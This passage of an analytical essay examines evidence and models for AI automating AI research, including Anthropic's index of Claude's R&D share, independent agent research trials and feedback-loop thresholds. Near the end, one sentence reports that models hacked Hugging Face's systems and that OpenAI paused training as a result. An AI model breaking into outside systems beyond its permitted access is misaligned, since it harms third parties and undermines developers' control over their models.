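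The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and describe its own work. In September 2026 it published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

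The index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the 26% took no time at all and the rest went on at the old pace, research would be

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if agents do many tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

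OpenAI similarly reported that month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

According to another OpenAI figure, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research computation that goes to running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth shows that OpenAI adopted the models quickly, but it doesn't measure how much they sped up research.

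CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes outsiders' evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would track the actual use of AI in research better than capability tests do, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

### Good engineering and poor judgement

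*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few independent tests. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to rented chips. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

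The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They fixed crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of trying a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a paper with many of the same faults, though that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

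The sample of two questions is very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Developers have released stronger models since. A more fundamental uncertainty is how much frontier development needs open-ended research. If most gains come from raising a known score, agents that are good at engineering may already be enough to speed up a leader considerably.

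### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- *The return to research.* Better methods have made training about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
- *The extra research effort gained from each point on Epoch AI's index.* This is the hardest to measure.
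- *The points gained from greater efficiency.* They estimate 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

The product must exceed 1, so each point has to raise research effort by at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%.

For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That works out at

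4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% for each point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity, the yearly improvement. The threefold figure is a 2024 estimate for pretraining alone, and Epoch AI has since suggested tenfold for the whole stack. If research effort still tripled each year, the tenfold figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would pass it. But in a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain comes to about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

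The same figures give a rough value for *s* in the gap model. If better methods bring 7 points a year and each point of lead makes research 9% faster, a leader gains about 7 × 0.09 ≈ 0.6 extra points a year for every point it is ahead.

| Productivity gain from AI | Gain per point | *s* if methods improve 3-fold a year | *s* if methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 0.3 | 0.65 |
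| 4 times | 9% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

These values are probably too high, because they assume that progress rises in proportion to research effort and that followers can't use the leader's models. Nobody has measured *d* directly, so it isn't clear whether *s* is above or below *d*. But even the lower values could noticeably widen a lead a developer already has from owning more chips.

### When joining the parts becomes the limit

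Agents seem to do best on self-contained work with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in developers' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on another well-defined task, rerunning the code behind published papers. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

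Joining the parts of a stack is more like debugging. Someone has to work out why two changes that worked separately fail together, as Moonshot did when its new optimiser clashed with DeepSeek's attention design. If the fault appears only in a large run, an agent can't try thousands of fixes. None of these tests measures this kind of work directly, but they suggest that agents will speed up work on the separate parts first.

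Cunningham and colleagues show why that could bring only a "growth spurt". Suppose training has two necessary steps, each using half the computation, and agents can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process

1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as efficient.

A further tenfold improvement raises this only to 1.98, and no improvement to the second step can take it past 2. The rapid gains end unless agents start to improve the first step too. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

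Human review has become a similar limit at Anthropic because Claude writes so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The more modular the code, the less of it a reviewer has to understand at once, so a developer with clear internal interfaces should get more from its agents.

Agents could also make coupling easier to deal with. Much of the burden it placed on DeepSeek was probably the time engineers spent rewriting software. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at much simpler engineering of this general kind. If agents learn to do the harder version, a follower could adapt its stack to a leader's published design in weeks instead of months. Automation would then raise *d* as well as *s*, even if the stack became no more modular.

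### Reasons to expect a widening lead

A leader can decide who else benefits from its research models. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited what it could do in frontier AI research. Followers that rent a restricted model presumably get less help than the leader's own staff get from the unrestricted version. Like other restrictions on release, such limits also leave rivals less to distil.

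The leader may also have more chips to run its agents on. If better models bring in more revenue, it can buy even more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can operate within a single firm long before AI has much effect on the wider economy. They warn that small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in capability.

New methods might spread more slowly than the old ones did. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that today's models understand the transformer because people have written so much about it. When an AI invents a method inside one firm, no such literature exists, so the firm has to generate many examples to teach its next model. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". A follower's agents would be even worse off, since they might never have seen the method.

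Forethought doesn't expect such problems to stop an acceleration, because they slow each stage by roughly the same proportion. If three stages of progress would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each stage still takes half as long as the one before. Data that is better than anything human experts can produce will also be harder to make, but Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the total time.

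### Reasons to expect followers to keep up

Automated research has not yet visibly changed the gaps between developers. Epoch AI found a roughly constant lag for open models as of April 2026. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four companies' scores on a leaderboard based on human votes ranged from 1,481 for OpenAI to 1,503 for Anthropic in March. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. However, Claude was leading less than 1% of Anthropic's research a month earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about the effects of heavily automated research.

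Extra agents also bring diminishing returns. In Clark and Baldwin's model, the best of 100 attempts to redesign a part is worth about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A leader with ten times as many agents working on the same part would therefore get a result only about 30% better. It can spread its agents over more parts instead, but it still needs chips to test each new idea.

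Computation may limit automated research in another way, because many of the best methods help mainly in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' data imply that efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025. Forethought notes that with training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months. Forethought accepts that this dependence on scale could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, but also sees a chance that larger computers will open up many methods that nobody can test today. Dependence on scale would make it harder for a leader to get far ahead through better methods alone, but it would not remove an advantage in chips.

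Leaders may also have to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face's systems. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If only the leader pauses, followers have time to catch up. The more of its research the leader has automated, the more progress it loses by switching off its agents.
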